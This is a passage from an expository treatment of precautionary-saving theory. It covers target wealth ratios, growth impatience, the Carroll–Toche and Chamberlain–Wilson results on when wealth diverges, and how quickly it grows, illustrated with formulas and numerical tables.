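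Harmenberg deals with the problem by weighting people by their permanent income. In his example, everyone starts with the same permanent income, and then half get a 50% rise and half a 50% cut. Those who got a rise now earn 75% of all permanent income. Suppose everyone also had wealth worth four years of income before these changes. Ignoring interest and new saving, this wealth is now worth 2.67 years of income to those who got a rise and 8 years to the others. The simple average rises from 4 to 5.33, but the average weighted by income is 0.75 × 2.67 + 0.25 × 8, which is still 4.

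This works for any distribution of lasting shocks, since weighting 1/ψ by ψ always gives exactly one. To follow the income-weighted distribution through time, Harmenberg simulates m as usual but draws each lasting shock with its probability multiplied by ψ. Good shocks then come up more often and bad ones less often. Szeidl's proof carries over with these new probabilities, so the income-weighted distribution settles down if

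log[(βR)^(1/γ) / G] < E[ψ log ψ]

Growth impatience implies this condition. If lasting shocks are lognormal with variance σ², all the requirements become limits on the logarithm of the growth patience factor. That logarithm is −0.030 at Carroll and Shanker's values of β, R, γ and G.

| What exists | Log must be below | With 10% shocks | With 20% shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual target | −σ² | −0.010 | −0.040 |
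| Stable distribution of m | −σ²/2 | −0.005 | −0.020 |
| Pseudo-target | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stable income-weighted distribution | σ²/2 | 0.005 | 0.020 |

Only the first requirement fails with the larger shocks.

Total consumption depends on the income-weighted distribution, because each person's consumption is her permanent income times c(m). Under growth impatience, once this distribution has settled, total consumption, wealth and income all grow by the factor G. Carroll conjectured this, and Harmenberg proved it. The result is useful to economists who model a small country that trades at a fixed world interest rate, because total wealth stays in proportion to income without a special assumption, even if the interest rate differs from the rate at which people discount the future.

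If growth impatience holds but Szeidl's condition fails, the average of individual ratios of consumption to permanent income diverges from the ratio of total consumption to total permanent income. Carroll and Shanker simulated four million savers in such an economy for 2,000 years and looked at the last 1,000. The average ratio was still rising, and its logarithm seemed to follow a straight line. The covariance between the ratio and permanent income was becoming more negative, since the people with the highest ratios had the lowest incomes. The two trends offset each other in total consumption. Carroll and Shanker found the steady growth of the average by simulation and do not prove it.

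Even in a stable economy of this kind, the distribution of permanent income widens forever, because lasting shocks accumulate and no one dies. Carroll and Shanker prevent this by giving each saver a constant chance of death, which also changes the condition for total wealth to keep pace with income.

### How patient can the saver be?

Strong growth impatience becomes a limit on the discount factor if we solve it for β:

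β < (G / E[1/ψ])^γ / R

The table gives the limit for γ = 2, with lognormal lasting shocks.

| Income growth | Standard deviation of lasting shocks | Limit on β at R = 1.04 | Limit on β at R = 1.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.9615 | 0.9091 |
| None | 10% | 0.9425 | 0.8911 |
| 3% | None | 1.0201 | 0.9645 |
| 3% | 10% | 0.9999 | 0.9454 |
| 3% | 15% | 0.9752 | 0.9220 |
| 3% | 20% | 0.9417 | 0.8903 |

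Without income growth or lasting shocks, the limit on β is 1/R, which gives the familiar condition βR < 1. With 3% income growth, a 4% return and no lasting shocks, the limit is above one, so every saver who discounts the future at all has a target. Lasting shocks of the baseline size bring the limit back to just under one. With 15% shocks it is 0.975, still high enough for a saver with β = 0.96 to have a target. With 20% shocks her β exceeds the limit, as in Carroll and Shanker's example.

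A higher return always lowers the limit on patience. Someone with β = 0.96, income growth of 3% and lasting shocks of 10% comfortably meets the condition at a 4% return, but at 10% she is too patient to meet it. She still has an optimal plan, because a higher return makes return impatience easier to satisfy when γ is 2.

The upper limit on the discount factor also depends on risk aversion, γ. With 3% income growth, 10% shocks and a 4% return, the limit falls to about 0.981 as γ approaches one and rises to 1.06 at γ = 5. A saver with a high γ dislikes uneven consumption, so even if she is very patient, she doesn't want her consumption to grow as fast as her income.

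Without lasting shocks, the target grows without bound as β approaches the limit. With lasting shocks and finite human wealth, strong growth impatience is sufficient for a target but not necessary. For example, with the baseline growth and shocks and β exactly at its limit of 0.9999, a very rich saver spends 1.95% of her resources plus 1.95% of her human wealth, which adds about 2 years of permanent income. To keep m steady, she could spend only 1.95% of her resources plus about 1 year of permanent income. She spends about one year's income more than that, so m still falls on average at very high wealth, and a finite target exists.

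When β is slightly above the limit, m falls on average over a middle range and rises only at an extremely high level. Even at β = 1, that level would be about 20,000 years of permanent income. With 20% shocks and β = 0.96, the saver is further past the limit, and Carroll and Shanker find no target.

### How large the target becomes

The equation for the target contains c(m), which usually has to be computed numerically. Carroll and Toche (2009), in *A Tractable Model of Buffer Stock Saving*, reduce all risk to a single event, which makes an exact formula possible. Each year a worker loses her job with probability δ, after which she never has any income again. While she is employed, her pay grows by the factor Γ each year.

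A worker who has lost her job faces no more risk. By the argument for a saver who lives on wealth alone, she spends the share κ = 1 − (βR)^(1/γ)/R of her wealth each year. An employed worker fears the drop in spending that would come with losing her job. Write D for next year's spending if she keeps the job, divided by next year's spending if she loses it. At the target, her spending grows in step with her pay, and the first-order condition becomes

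1 = (βR / Γ^γ) · (1 − δ + δ · D^γ)

Solving it for D gives

D^γ = 1 + (Γ^γ / (βR) − 1) / δ

The drop must be this large for precaution to offset impatience exactly. The more impatient the worker, the larger the threatened drop must be to stop her from spending her wealth.

The remaining step is to find the wealth that produces this drop. Let b be the wealth she starts the year with, measured in years of pay, so that m = b + 1. If she lost her job she would spend κb, so while employed she spends Dκb. To keep b constant she must spend 1 + b(1 − Γ/R), her pay plus the part of her return that isn't needed for growth. Setting the two equal gives

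b = 1 / (Dκ + Γ/R − 1)

Carroll and Jeanne (2009), in *A Tractable Model of Precautionary Reserves, Net Foreign Assets, or Sovereign Wealth Funds*, add a chance of death to the same formula and use it to explain how much wealth the residents of a developing country want to hold. They show that the target rises with patience and with the risk of losing one's job, and falls when pay grows faster.

The table applies the formula to a worker with γ = 2, R = 1.04 and δ = 2.5%. This value of δ implies an average working life of forty years. Targets are values of m, in years of pay.

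| β | Target if pay is constant | Drop in spending on losing the job, pay constant | Target if pay grows by 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 11.4 | 48% | 7.0 |
| 0.95 | 65.6 | 18% | 13.8 |
| 0.96 | 499 | 3% | 16.7 |
| 0.961 | 1,430 | 1% | 17.0 |
| 0.99 | No target | – | 38.6 |

With constant pay, the limit on β is 1/1.04, or 0.9615. As β rises, the target grows slowly at first and then very steeply. Close to the limit it is about 0.8/(1 − βR), so it doubles each time the gap between βR and one halves. A worker just short of the limit is barely impatient, so even a tiny precautionary motive stops her running down her wealth. The motive becomes that small only when she is so rich that losing all her future pay would hardly change her spending.

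The targets are much higher than Carroll and Shanker's because this worker never gets her income back after losing her job, while their saver gets hers back after a bad year. A lower risk of job loss reduces the target but doesn't change the limit on β. For example, if δ is 0.5% instead of 2.5%, the target at β = 0.95 falls from 65.6 to 24.0, but it still goes to infinity as β approaches 0.9615.

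The limit on β rises if pay grows faster in riskier jobs. In Carroll and Toche's own version, pay growth rises with the risk of losing the job so that expected income doesn't change. If expected income is flat and δ is 2.5%, pay has to grow by about 2.6% a year for those who keep their jobs. The limit then rises from 0.9615 to 1.01, so every worker who discounts the future has a target. Carroll and Toche stress that this is not a precautionary effect. A worker who expects rapid raises for as long as she keeps her job is less inclined to let her wealth grow faster than her pay.

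The last column of the table shows the same effect with pay growth of 3%. As β approaches 0.9615, the target of the worker with constant pay goes to infinity, but the target of the worker with growing pay reaches only about 17 years of pay. Even if she did not discount the future at all (β = 1), her target would be about 62 years of pay.

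## Why does wealth diverge when the discount factor times the return reaches one?

With constant pay, target wealth for Carroll and Toche's worker grows without bound as β approaches 0.9615, where βR equals one. At that value the return on saving exactly offsets discounting, so a saver without risk would want to spend the same amount every year. In the approximate formula for expected consumption growth, the impatience term ln(βR)/γ becomes zero, leaving only the precautionary term. That term shrinks as wealth rises but stays positive, so the two terms don't cancel at any level of wealth.

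This makes it plausible that wealth has no limit but doesn't prove it. If precaution faded fast enough, wealth might rise by less and less each year and level off. Several economists ruled this out between the 1970s and 2000, starting with the case of savers who neither discount the future nor earn interest.

### No discounting and no interest

Yaari (1976), in *A law of large numbers in the theory of consumer's choice under uncertainty*, set both β and R to one. His consumer lives for T years and draws her income each year from the same distribution. She may borrow at no interest as long as she can repay by the end of her life. Yaari proved that as T grows, her consumption in any given year tends to her average income, because good and bad years average out over a long life.

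Her wealth then has no target. It changes each year by the difference between her income and her average income. If she earns either 50 or 150 each year with equal probability and spends 100, her wealth after 100 years has a standard deviation of 500, and she is about as likely to be in debt as to have savings.

*Optimal Intertemporal Consumption under Uncertainty* (Chamberlain and Wilson, 2000) describes Schechtman's 1976 result for a saver who cannot borrow. Her consumption still tends to average income, though only as both the length of her life and her age go to infinity. Her wealth now goes to infinity too.

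Schechtman (1973) worked out this argument in his Berkeley thesis, *Some Applications of Competitive Prices to Dynamic Programming Problems Under Uncertainty*. Suppose that a saver's income averages 100. If she knew every future income in advance and had a long enough life ahead, she would spend 100 a year, or everything she had if she had less. Schechtman found that under uncertainty she spends less than 100 at every level of wealth, and gets close to 100 only as her wealth goes to infinity. He had thought it natural to expect the same spending in both cases.

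His proof uses h(M), the advantage of starting a very long life with resources M instead of nothing. Over such a life her utility averages u(100) a year, whatever she starts with. The advantage therefore satisfies

h(M) = u(C) − u(100) + E[h(M − C + next year's income)]

Suppose she spent exactly 100. The first two terms on the right would cancel, and next year's resources would equal M plus a gamble that is zero on average. But h is strictly concave, so the gamble would lower the expected value of h, and the right side would be smaller than the left. So her spending can never equal 100. It is zero when she has nothing and varies continuously with M, so it can't exceed 100 without equaling 100 at some M. She therefore always spends less than she earns on average, and her resources always rise on average.

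In *The permanent income hypothesis* (1977), Bewley kept the ban on borrowing but allowed for discounting and let income and tastes follow any stationary random process (one whose statistical behaviour doesn't change over time). By Chamberlain and Wilson's account, he found that marginal utility tends to a constant as the horizon and the saver's age go to infinity and β goes to one. Income risk eventually stops affecting her spending.

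In these results, consumption stays finite even where wealth does not, because wealth that earns no interest adds almost nothing to yearly spending when a saver spreads it over an endless life. At a return of 4%, resources of 10,000 can pay for about 385 a year forever. Chamberlain and Wilson show that when a saver discounts the future and earns interest, her consumption does not settle at a finite level if her income is uncertain enough and βR is at least one.

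### Certain income when βR equals one

The role of uncertainty is easiest to see by comparison with a case that has none. Let R = 1.04 and β = 1/1.04, and suppose the saver knows all her future income but can't borrow. She wants to spend the same amount every year, and only the ban on borrowing can prevent it. Her consumption never falls from one year to the next, because if it did, she would gain by saving a little more in the earlier year.

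Chamberlain and Wilson prove that her consumption converges to the highest level she could sustain forever if she started with no savings in some year. For a start in year t, with x standing for income, that level is

y_t = ((R − 1)/R) · (x_t + x_{t+1}/R + x_{t+2}/R² + …)

For example, let her income alternate between 50 and 150. Then y_t is 100.98 in a year of high income and 99.02 in a year of low income. If she starts in a low year without savings, she spends 50, because that is all she has, and then 100.98 every year after that. She saves 49.02 out of each 150, which grows by the following year to the 50.98 she needs to add to her low income. Her resources never exceed 150.

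If she could borrow, she would spend 99.02 every year from the start. The ban on borrowing cuts her spending by nearly half in the first year and raises it by about 2 in every later year. Chamberlain and Wilson conclude that, in general, tighter borrowing limits never lower the level at which consumption settles, provided they leave the present value of what the consumer can spend unchanged.

### The proof when income is random

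If a coin toss instead decides each year whether she earns 50 or 150, her average income is still 100 and βR is still one, but her consumption and wealth go to infinity with probability one. Chamberlain and Wilson's proof, which they first circulated in 1984, works for almost any random income. Schechtman and Bewley used a version of the same idea but combined it with the law of large numbers or a relative of it, which restricted them to stationary processes.

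The proof follows v′(M), the marginal value of resources, which is the amount that one more unit now would add to her expected lifetime utility. She could save that unit and have R more units next year. Seen from today, this is worth βR · E[v′(M′)], so

v′(M) ≥ βR · E[v′(M′)]

Now multiply the marginal value in year t by (βR)^t and call the result X_t:

X_t = (βR)^t · v′(M_t)

The inequality means that, given everything she knows in year t, the expected value of X_{t+1} is no higher than X_t. A random sequence with this property is called a supermartingale. X_t is also never negative, and by a theorem of Doob's from 1953, a non-negative supermartingale converges with probability one to a finite limit.

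X can't swing back and forth forever. Suppose it is now 1. Its chance of ever reaching 2 is at most one half, because otherwise a gambler who waited for it to reach 2 would profit on average, and X never rises on average. The probability that X climbs from 1 to 2 ten separate times is therefore at most one half to the tenth power, or 1 in 1,024. The bound halves with each further climb, so the probability that X swings between 1 and 2 forever is zero. The same argument works for any other pair of levels.

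If βR is above one, (βR)^t grows without bound while X_t converges to a finite limit, so v′(M_t) must go to zero. She could always spend an extra unit at once, so the marginal utility of consumption is never above v′(M_t) and also goes to zero. Her consumption therefore goes to infinity, and so do her resources, which are at least as large. This part of the argument requires no uncertainty, only that she is sure to receive some income at some time.

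If βR equals one, X_t is v′(M_t), and we know only that it converges. When income is certain, its limit is positive and consumption settles at a finite level. Chamberlain and Wilson show that this cannot happen when income is random.

Suppose consumption had some chance of settling. Then the saver could at some point reach a position from which her spending would stay within a narrow band forever with a probability close to one, say 99%. Suppose the band is 119 to 121 a year. At a return of 4%, the present value of that spending, including this year's, is between 3,094 and 3,146. It has to match her present resources plus the present value of all her later income. If these came to less, she would run out of money, and if they came to more, the surplus would grow by 4% a year without limit and she would not keep spending only about 120 a year. The present value of her later income would therefore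 have to fall in a range 52 wide, which she could calculate today.

With coin-toss income, however, the present value of her earnings from next year on has a mean of 2,500 and a standard deviation of about 175, whatever has happened so far. The chance that it falls in any given range of width 52 is about 12% at most, which contradicts the 99%. So v′(M_t) can't converge to a positive number, and consumption and wealth go to infinity.

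The proof uses the fact that she spends more and more as her wealth grows without limit. Chamberlain and Wilson derive this from their assumption that utility lies between zero and an upper limit B, so lifetime utility cannot exceed B/(1 − β). Because each extra unit of wealth adds less lifetime utility than the one before, the marginal value of wealth is no higher than its average value, so v′(M) ≤ B/((1 − β)M). Take u(C) = C/(1 + C), for which B = 1, and β = 0.96. At M = 10,000 the marginal value is at most 0.0025, and marginal utility can be that low only if she spends at least 19. At M = 1,000,000 she spends at least 199. She actually spends far more, but the proof only needs a lower limit that keeps rising.

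### How uncertain income has to be

When βR equals one, Chamberlain and Wilson's condition on income applies to the present value of everything the saver will earn from now on. For some fixed ε above zero, the probability that this present value falls outside any given interval of length ε must be greater than ε, whatever has happened so far. If income has a highest possible value, the condition holds whenever the variance of this present value, given what the saver knows, always stays above some fixed positive number. Coin-toss income meets the condition.

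Random income alone does not guarantee that wealth diverges. In Carroll and Toche's model, a worker loses her job at an unknown date and never earns anything again. She is certain to lose it eventually, and after that she faces no uncertainty. If βR equals one, she then spends the same amount every year, and her wealth stays where it was when she lost her job. Before that date she has no target wealth and keeps accumulating, but her consumption still ends up finite.

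When βR equals one, wealth therefore diverges only if income risk never ends. A saver whose income becomes certain, for example because she retires on a fixed pension, stops accumulating at that point, however large the earlier risks were. If βR is above one, her consumption keeps rising even after the risk has gone.

βR can equal one exactly by design. In studying the best quantity of money, Bewley considered an asset whose nominal return exactly offsets discounting. If prices stay within fixed limits, consumers who hold this asset are in the same position as Chamberlain and Wilson's saver, and with uncertain enough income, each would eventually consume without bound. An economy with limited output can't provide this for everyone, so prices can't stay within those limits forever.

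### Is there an economic explanation?

Schechtman's thesis gives a partial explanation for prudent savers, whose marginal utility is convex. In that case v′ is convex too, so the average of v′(M′) is at least v′ at the average of M′. If βR is at least one, the inequality at the start of the proof then gives

v′(M) ≥ E[v′(M′)] ≥ v′(E[M′])

Because v′ falls as resources rise, E[M′] must be at least M. At every level of resources, the saver therefore expects to have at least as much next year as she has now. This means she has no target, which is a level above which she would expect her resources to fall.

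With R = 1.04 and an average income of 100, this means she never spends more than 96.2 plus 3.85% of her resources. At resources of 10,000 the limit is 481, which is what she would spend if she earned 100 every year for certain and βR were one. If she has log utility, Schechtman's results also imply that she spends at least a share 1 − β of her resources, which is 385 with resources of 10,000 if βR is one.

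However, a rising expectation doesn't prove that wealth goes to infinity. With large lasting shocks, a rich saver's expected ratio of resources to income can rise every year while a typical saver's ratio falls. The convergence theorem supplies the missing step in the proof, including for savers who aren't prudent.

Chamberlain and Wilson call their result perhaps surprisingly strong and write that the proof "does not provide a very convincing economic explanation". Diminishing marginal utility must play some part, because the result fails if utility is linear over a wide enough range and income is bounded. A saver with linear utility and βR equal to one doesn't care when she consumes, so she may as well spend her income as she receives it.

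Chamberlain and Wilson consider the obvious explanation, that risk-averse people save more when the future is uncertain, slightly misleading. It accounts for higher average wealth in the long run, but not for consumption that grows without bound. It can also be wrong over any finite number of years.

They support the second point with an example. Suppose each year's income equals last year's multiplied by a random number that averages one, and utility is quadratic over a wide range. Over a horizon of T years, the saver's best plan is to spend all her income every year. More risk doesn't change her spending. The consumption she expects in any later year equals her income today, so consumption doesn't tend to rise.

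They don't discuss one limit of the example. If income followed this rule forever, it would shrink towards zero on almost every path, even though its expected value never changed. Suppose income starts at 1 and the random number is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chances. After 100 years the average over all possible paths is still 1, but the median is about 0.0000006. A very few paths with enormous values keep the average up. Once income is that small, the present value of future income is nearly certain to be close to zero, so the uncertainty condition fails. The example therefore shows that risk aversion doesn't push consumption up over a finite horizon, but the theorem doesn't apply to it over an infinite one.

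The same arithmetic helps explain what happens to marginal utility. If βR equals one and the borrowing limit never binds, expected marginal utility is the same in every future year, yet on almost every path marginal utility goes to zero as consumption goes to infinity. Rare runs of bad luck keep the average up, because they leave the saver consuming almost nothing, with enormous marginal utility.

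This also determines whether she can reach the borrowing limit. Carroll and Shanker's saver, who risks a year without income, never reaches it. If the marginal utility of living on current income alone has an upper bound, the unlucky paths can't keep average marginal utility from falling. Chamberlain and Wilson prove that in this case she has a positive probability of spending everything she has at least once, even though her wealth eventually goes to infinity.

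They add that the saver reaches zero savings on almost every path. That can't be true from every starting point, because she would then keep returning to zero savings forever and her wealth would never go to infinity.

None of this replaces the convergence theorem. Chamberlain and Wilson report that every explanation they could devise relied on it in the end.

### Which savers the theorems cover

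The results differ in the utility functions and the incomes they allow.

| Source | Utility | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Yaari | Defined for negative consumption too | Independent draws from one distribution |
| Schechtman | Finite marginal utility at zero consumption | Independent draws, with a highest value |
| Bewley, in *The permanent income hypothesis* | Finite utility and marginal utility at zero consumption | Any stationary process |
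| Sotomayor, in *On income fluctuations and capital gains* | May be unbounded | Independent draws from one distribution |
| Chamberlain and Wilson | Between zero and a highest value | Almost any process |

Chamberlain and Wilson extended some of the results in Sotomayor's 1984 paper from independent income draws to general income processes, but they required utility to be bounded.

No power utility function meets the requirement of bounded utility. Each is unbounded at low consumption, at high consumption or, for log utility, at both. When utility is bounded, a best plan exists however high the return is. The saver with γ = 0.5, β = 0.985 and R = 1.04 has a βR of 1.024, but she postpones spending forever, so there is no wealth path to study.

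If a saver with power utility has a best plan, most of the proof still works. When βR is above one, the proof uses only the first-order condition, so her consumption goes to infinity whatever γ is. When βR equals one, the proof also requires consumption to rise without limit as wealth does. This holds even without bounded utility, because with a positive return she is return impatient and spends at least the share of her resources that the richest savers spend, which is 3.85% at R = 1.04. The present-value step then works as before.

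The theorem also covers savers who can borrow. If a saver may owe up to 100 at 4% interest, we can treat her as taking out the whole loan at the start and keeping it forever. She is then in the same position as a saver who can't borrow, has 100 more to begin with and earns 4 less each year. Chamberlain and Wilson use this conversion for any borrowing limit, including one that depends on her circumstances. They also prove that a looser limit never leaves her with more wealth, whatever happens to her income, but her wealth still goes to infinity.

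They also allow the return to vary at random, with its long-run average taking the place of R. Ma and colleagues allow random returns too, but exclude these savers by assuming a generalised form of βR < 1.

When βR is below one, the convergence argument does not show whether wealth diverges, because (βR)^t goes to zero by itself and X_t can converge whatever wealth does. Wealth usually has a ceiling in this case if income fluctuates around a fixed average, but Schechtman and Escudero (1977), in *Some results on “an income fluctuation problem”*, gave an example in which wealth goes to infinity.

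### Growing income and the ratio of wealth to income

All these theorems describe the levels of consumption and wealth, while a target applies to the ratio of resources to permanent income. The same saver can therefore have a target ratio and still accumulate wealth without bound.

Take R = 1.04, γ = 2 and β = 0.97, so that βR is 1.009. Her permanent income grows by 3% a year on average, with lasting shocks of 10%. Without risk she would want her consumption to grow by 0.44% a year, which is much slower than her income. Her strong growth patience factor is

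(√1.0088 / 1.03) × 1.010 = 0.985

This is below one, so her ratio has a target. Since βR is above one, her consumption and resources also go to infinity with probability one. This happens because her income grows and her resources keep roughly in step with it. The table compares her with three other savers. The two with constant permanent income face only temporary shocks, and their income has a maximum.

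| β | Income growth | Lasting shocks | βR | Strong growth patience factor | Ratio of resources to income | Level of resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 3% | 10% | 0.998 | 0.980 | Has a target | Grows with income |
| 0.97 | 3% | 10% | 1.009 | 0.985 | Has a target | Grows with income |
| 0.96 | None | None | 0.998 | 0.999 | Has a target | Has a ceiling |
| 0.97 | None | None | 1.009 | 1.004 | No target | Goes to infinity |

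When income doesn't grow, raising β from 0.96 to 0.97 takes the saver's wealth from bounded to unbounded. When income grows by 3%, the same change raises her target somewhat but doesn't affect whether her wealth is bounded. The saver in the first row has βR below one, yet her resources still grow without limit, so βR ≥ 1 isn't necessary for the level of wealth to diverge.

Could a saver with βR of at least one have a stable ratio without growing income? Szeidl's condition for a stable distribution of ratios, with its terms rearranged, is

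log(βR)/γ < log G + E[log ψ]

The right-hand side is the yearly log growth of a typical saver's permanent income. If βR is at least one, the left-hand side is at least zero, so typical income has to grow for the inequality to hold. For the saver with β = 0.97, the left-hand side is 0.4% and the right-hand side is 2.5%.

Chamberlain and Wilson's reasoning also applies to m, the ratio of resources to permanent income. Without lasting shocks, dividing everything by permanent income gives the saver a return of R/G and a discount factor of βG^(1−γ). Her resources in this rescaled problem are m, so if the product βR/G^γ is one or more, m goes to infinity by the same argument. The product is below one exactly when growth impatience holds, so growth impatience is the requirement βR < 1 applied to a saver who measures her wealth in years of income.

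## How fast does wealth grow when it has no limit?

The divergence theorems describe what happens as time goes to infinity, so they don't show how fast wealth grows. If βR is 1.03, a rich saver's wealth can double within 25 to 50 years. If βR is exactly one and her income shocks are all temporary, her spending takes roughly ten thousand years to double.

### When βR is above one

A very rich saver who is return impatient keeps the share (βR)^(1/γ)/R of her resources and spends the rest. What she keeps earns the return, so by next year it has become

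R · (βR)^(1/γ)/R = (βR)^(1/γ)

times what she had. Her resources therefore grow each year by the absolute patience factor. Carroll and Shanker prove that expected consumption growth tends to the same factor as m rises. Since next year's pay hardly matters to someone so rich, growth is nearly the same after a good year as after a bad one.

Carroll and Shanker assume γ is above one. *A constraint on the dynamics of wealth concentration* (2022) derives the same limiting share for any positive γ, using the fact that a saver with twice the wealth and twice the income spends twice as much. Ma and Toda also cover every positive γ, but they assume a generalised form of βR < 1, which excludes savers whose wealth diverges.

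The table gives the doubling times that follow from the formula when income does not grow.

| β | R | γ | Share of wealth spent each year | Growth of wealth each year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 1.04 | 2 | 3.4% | 0.44% | 158 |
| 0.99 | 1.04 | 5 | 3.3% | 0.59% | 119 |
| 0.99 | 1.04 | 2 | 2.4% | 1.47% | 47.5 |
| 0.99 | 1.04 | 1 | 1.0% | 2.96% | 23.8 |
| 0.99 | 1.10 | 2 | 5.1% | 4.36% | 16.3 |
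| 0.99 | 1.10 | 1 | 1.0% | 8.90% | 8.1 |

Wealth grows much more slowly when risk aversion is high. A saver with γ = 5 dislikes uneven consumption so much that she spends most of her return each year, although she is as patient as the others, with β = 0.99. With γ = 1 she puts off more of her spending, and her wealth doubles five times as fast.

Wealth can't grow faster than the return, which would double untouched savings in 17.7 years at 4% and in 7.3 years at 10%. As γ falls, the growth rate of the saver's wealth approaches this limit. With β = 0.99 and R = 1.04, a saver with γ = 0.75 spends only about 0.03% of her wealth a year, and it doubles in 17.8 years. If γ is below about 0.74, return impatience fails and she has no best plan.

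### The years before she is rich

These rates apply to someone whose pay is a tiny part of her resources. A saver who starts with nothing accumulates wealth much faster in percentage terms, because she also saves from her pay.

Suppose β = 0.99, R = 1.04 and γ = 2, and a saver earns the same certain income every year. Her later income is worth 25 years of pay today. She treats it like any other wealth, so her resources plus the value of her later income grow by 1.47% a year from the start. If she begins with only her first year's pay, that total starts at 26 years of pay. Her resources in any later year are the total for that year minus 25 years of pay.

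| Year | Resources, in years of pay | Spending, in years of pay | Growth of resources over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.63 | 38% |
| 25 | 12.4 | 0.91 | 4.4% |
| 50 | 28.9 | 1.31 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 86.8 | 2.72 | 1.9% |
| 200 | 456 | 11.7 | 1.5% |

She spends less than she earns for the first 31 years. After that the return on her savings pays for the excess.

If her pay is risky, she saves more than this. Carroll and Shanker show that she never spends more than she would if her pay were certain, and never less than the share of her resources that the richest savers spend. With these values, the two limits are 0.61 years of pay apart at every level of wealth, so risk can add at most 0.61 years of pay to what she saves in a year. That is a lot for someone with two years of pay in the bank but almost nothing for someone with a thousand. Risk therefore raises the level of her wealth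 without changing its long-run growth rate.

If her permanent income rose by 3% a year, she would be growth impatient, and her wealth would grow at 3% along with her income rather than 1.47%. The absolute patience factor determines how fast wealth grows only for a saver who is not growth impatient.

### When βR equals one

If βR is one, the absolute patience factor is also one, and wealth no longer grows exponentially. At R = 1.04 and with constant average income, the saver spends at least 3.85% of her resources each year. This uses up the whole return, so her resources can rise by at most her income for the year. Her resources also never fall on average, so her wealth grows on average by between zero and one year's income per year.

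The approximation for expected consumption growth that Violante takes from Blanchard and Mankiw narrows this down. It comes from expanding the first-order condition to second order in the change in consumption. With βR at one only the precautionary term remains. Write C for consumption and s² for the variance of its change over a year:

expected change in C ≈ ((γ + 1)/2) · s²/C

To see what this implies over many years, consider the square of her consumption. If consumption changes by d, its square changes by 2Cd + d². The expected value of 2Cd is (γ + 1)s², and the expected value of d² is about s². Together they give

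expected change in C² ≈ (γ + 2) · s²

The right-hand side does not depend on C. If s² is constant, the average of C² rises by the same amount every year, so consumption grows roughly in proportion to the square root of time.

The remaining task is to find s. A rich saver spreads a temporary windfall over all future years, so her yearly spending rises by r/(1 + r) of it, where r = R − 1. Violante derives this response for quadratic utility, and a saver with power utility comes close to it when she is far from the borrowing limit. At R = 1.04, she spends 3.85% of any windfall each year. If her income varies independently from year to year with a standard deviation of 20% of its average, her spending varies by 0.77% of average income, so s is 0.0077 when average income is 1.

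With γ = 2, the average of C² rises by 4 × 0.0077², or about 0.00024, each year. For her annual spending to double from one year's average income to two, C² must rise from 1 to 4, which takes about 12,700 years. Over that time, her savings grow from almost nothing to about 26 years of income. Each further doubling of her spending takes four times as long as the one before, so the next takes about 51,000 years.

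This approximation is least reliable at the start, when she has few savings and the borrowing limit matters. The limit forces her to cut spending in some bad years and stops her from running up debts that would hold back later spending. Treating it as a floor that her wealth bounces off shortens the first doubling to between about 8,000 and 12,700 years. The limit matters less once she has saved a few years' income.

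Wealth grows faster when the return is higher, because the saver spends more of each windfall and her consumption varies more. At R = 1.10, with β lowered to keep βR at one, the first doubling takes about 2,300 years. Higher risk aversion also speeds growth, cutting the time from about 16,900 years at γ = 1 to 7,200 at γ = 5. When βR is above one, higher risk aversion instead slows growth, because it discourages the saver from letting her consumption rise. That effect is absent when βR equals one, where wealth grows only because of precaution, which is stronger when γ is high.

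Random walks offer another way to see why her consumption eventually rises past every limit. For whole numbers γ, the two approximations above describe a random walk's distance from the origin in γ + 2 dimensions. Such a walk eventually moves away for good in three or more dimensions, whereas in two it keeps returning near its starting point. Log utility corresponds to three dimensions and γ = 2 to four. As γ falls towards zero, the number of dimensions falls towards two, which fits the finding that consumption can fail to diverge when utility is linear.

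### Income shocks that last

Independent yearly shocks are the mildest kind of income risk, because a bad year doesn't make the next one more likely to be bad. If part of each shock carries over into later years, the saver's expected lifetime income changes by more, so she adjusts her spending by more. When a fraction φ of a shock remains after one year, φ² after two years and so on, her spending changes by r/(1 + r − φ) times the initial shock.

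In the next table, the overall standard deviation of income stays at 20%, so each new shock is smaller when shocks last longer. The table also uses γ = 2, R = 1.04 and βR = 1.

| Share of a shock left after a year | Response of spending to a shock | Standard deviation of the yearly change in spending | Years for spending to double from average income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8% | 0.77% of average income | 12,700 |
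| 0.5 | 7.4% | 1.28% | 4,600 |
| 0.9 | 28.6% | 2.49% | 1,200 |

Even highly persistent shocks leave the first doubling more than a thousand years away.

Violante shows that spending moves one for one with income when shocks are permanent. Suppose permanent shocks to a saver's pay have a standard deviation of 10% a year. As long as she depends almost entirely on her pay, her consumption also varies by about 10% a year, and at γ = 2 precaution adds 1.5 percentage points a year to its expected growth, about 170 times the figure for temporary shocks. The effect weakens as she accumulates wealth, falling to about 0.4 points once her wealth is worth as much as her future pay, and to 0.015 points once future pay is only a tenth of the two combined.

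When βR = 1 and average income is constant, permanent shocks of this kind eventually stop consumption growth. Income shrinks towards zero on almost every path, so the saver ends up living on her wealth with almost no income left to be uncertain about, and her consumption should settle at a finite level.

### Exact solutions

Few exact formulas exist for this problem. Roulleau-Pasdeloup (2025), in *Explicit Consumption Functions with Borrowing Constraints*, derives one for a saver who cannot borrow, has a constant and certain income, and earns no interest, along with a close approximation for low positive interest rates. His saver is impatient, so she runs her wealth down to the borrowing limit in finite time. Until then her consumption falls at the rate (ρ − r)/γ, where ρ is her discount rate. This rate is the continuous-time counterpart of the absolute patience factor, which is below one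 here, so his solution for an impatient saver is consistent with the growth rates given above for patient savers.

His formula does not extend to βR of one or more, but we don't need it for a saver with constant, certain income. She never wants to borrow, so the borrowing limit never affects her, and she spends a fixed share of her resources and later income combined. Her figures in the table are therefore exact.

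With risky income, an exact solution exists for another type of utility, in which absolute risk aversion is the same number α at every level of consumption. As Violante notes, Cantor proved in 1985 that income risk then lowers the spending of a saver who can borrow by a constant amount, whatever her wealth. Her spending still rises by r/(1 + r) of a temporary windfall. If the shocks follow a normal distribution, the first-order condition gives the expected change in consumption exactly:

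expected change in C = ln(βR)/α + α · s²/2

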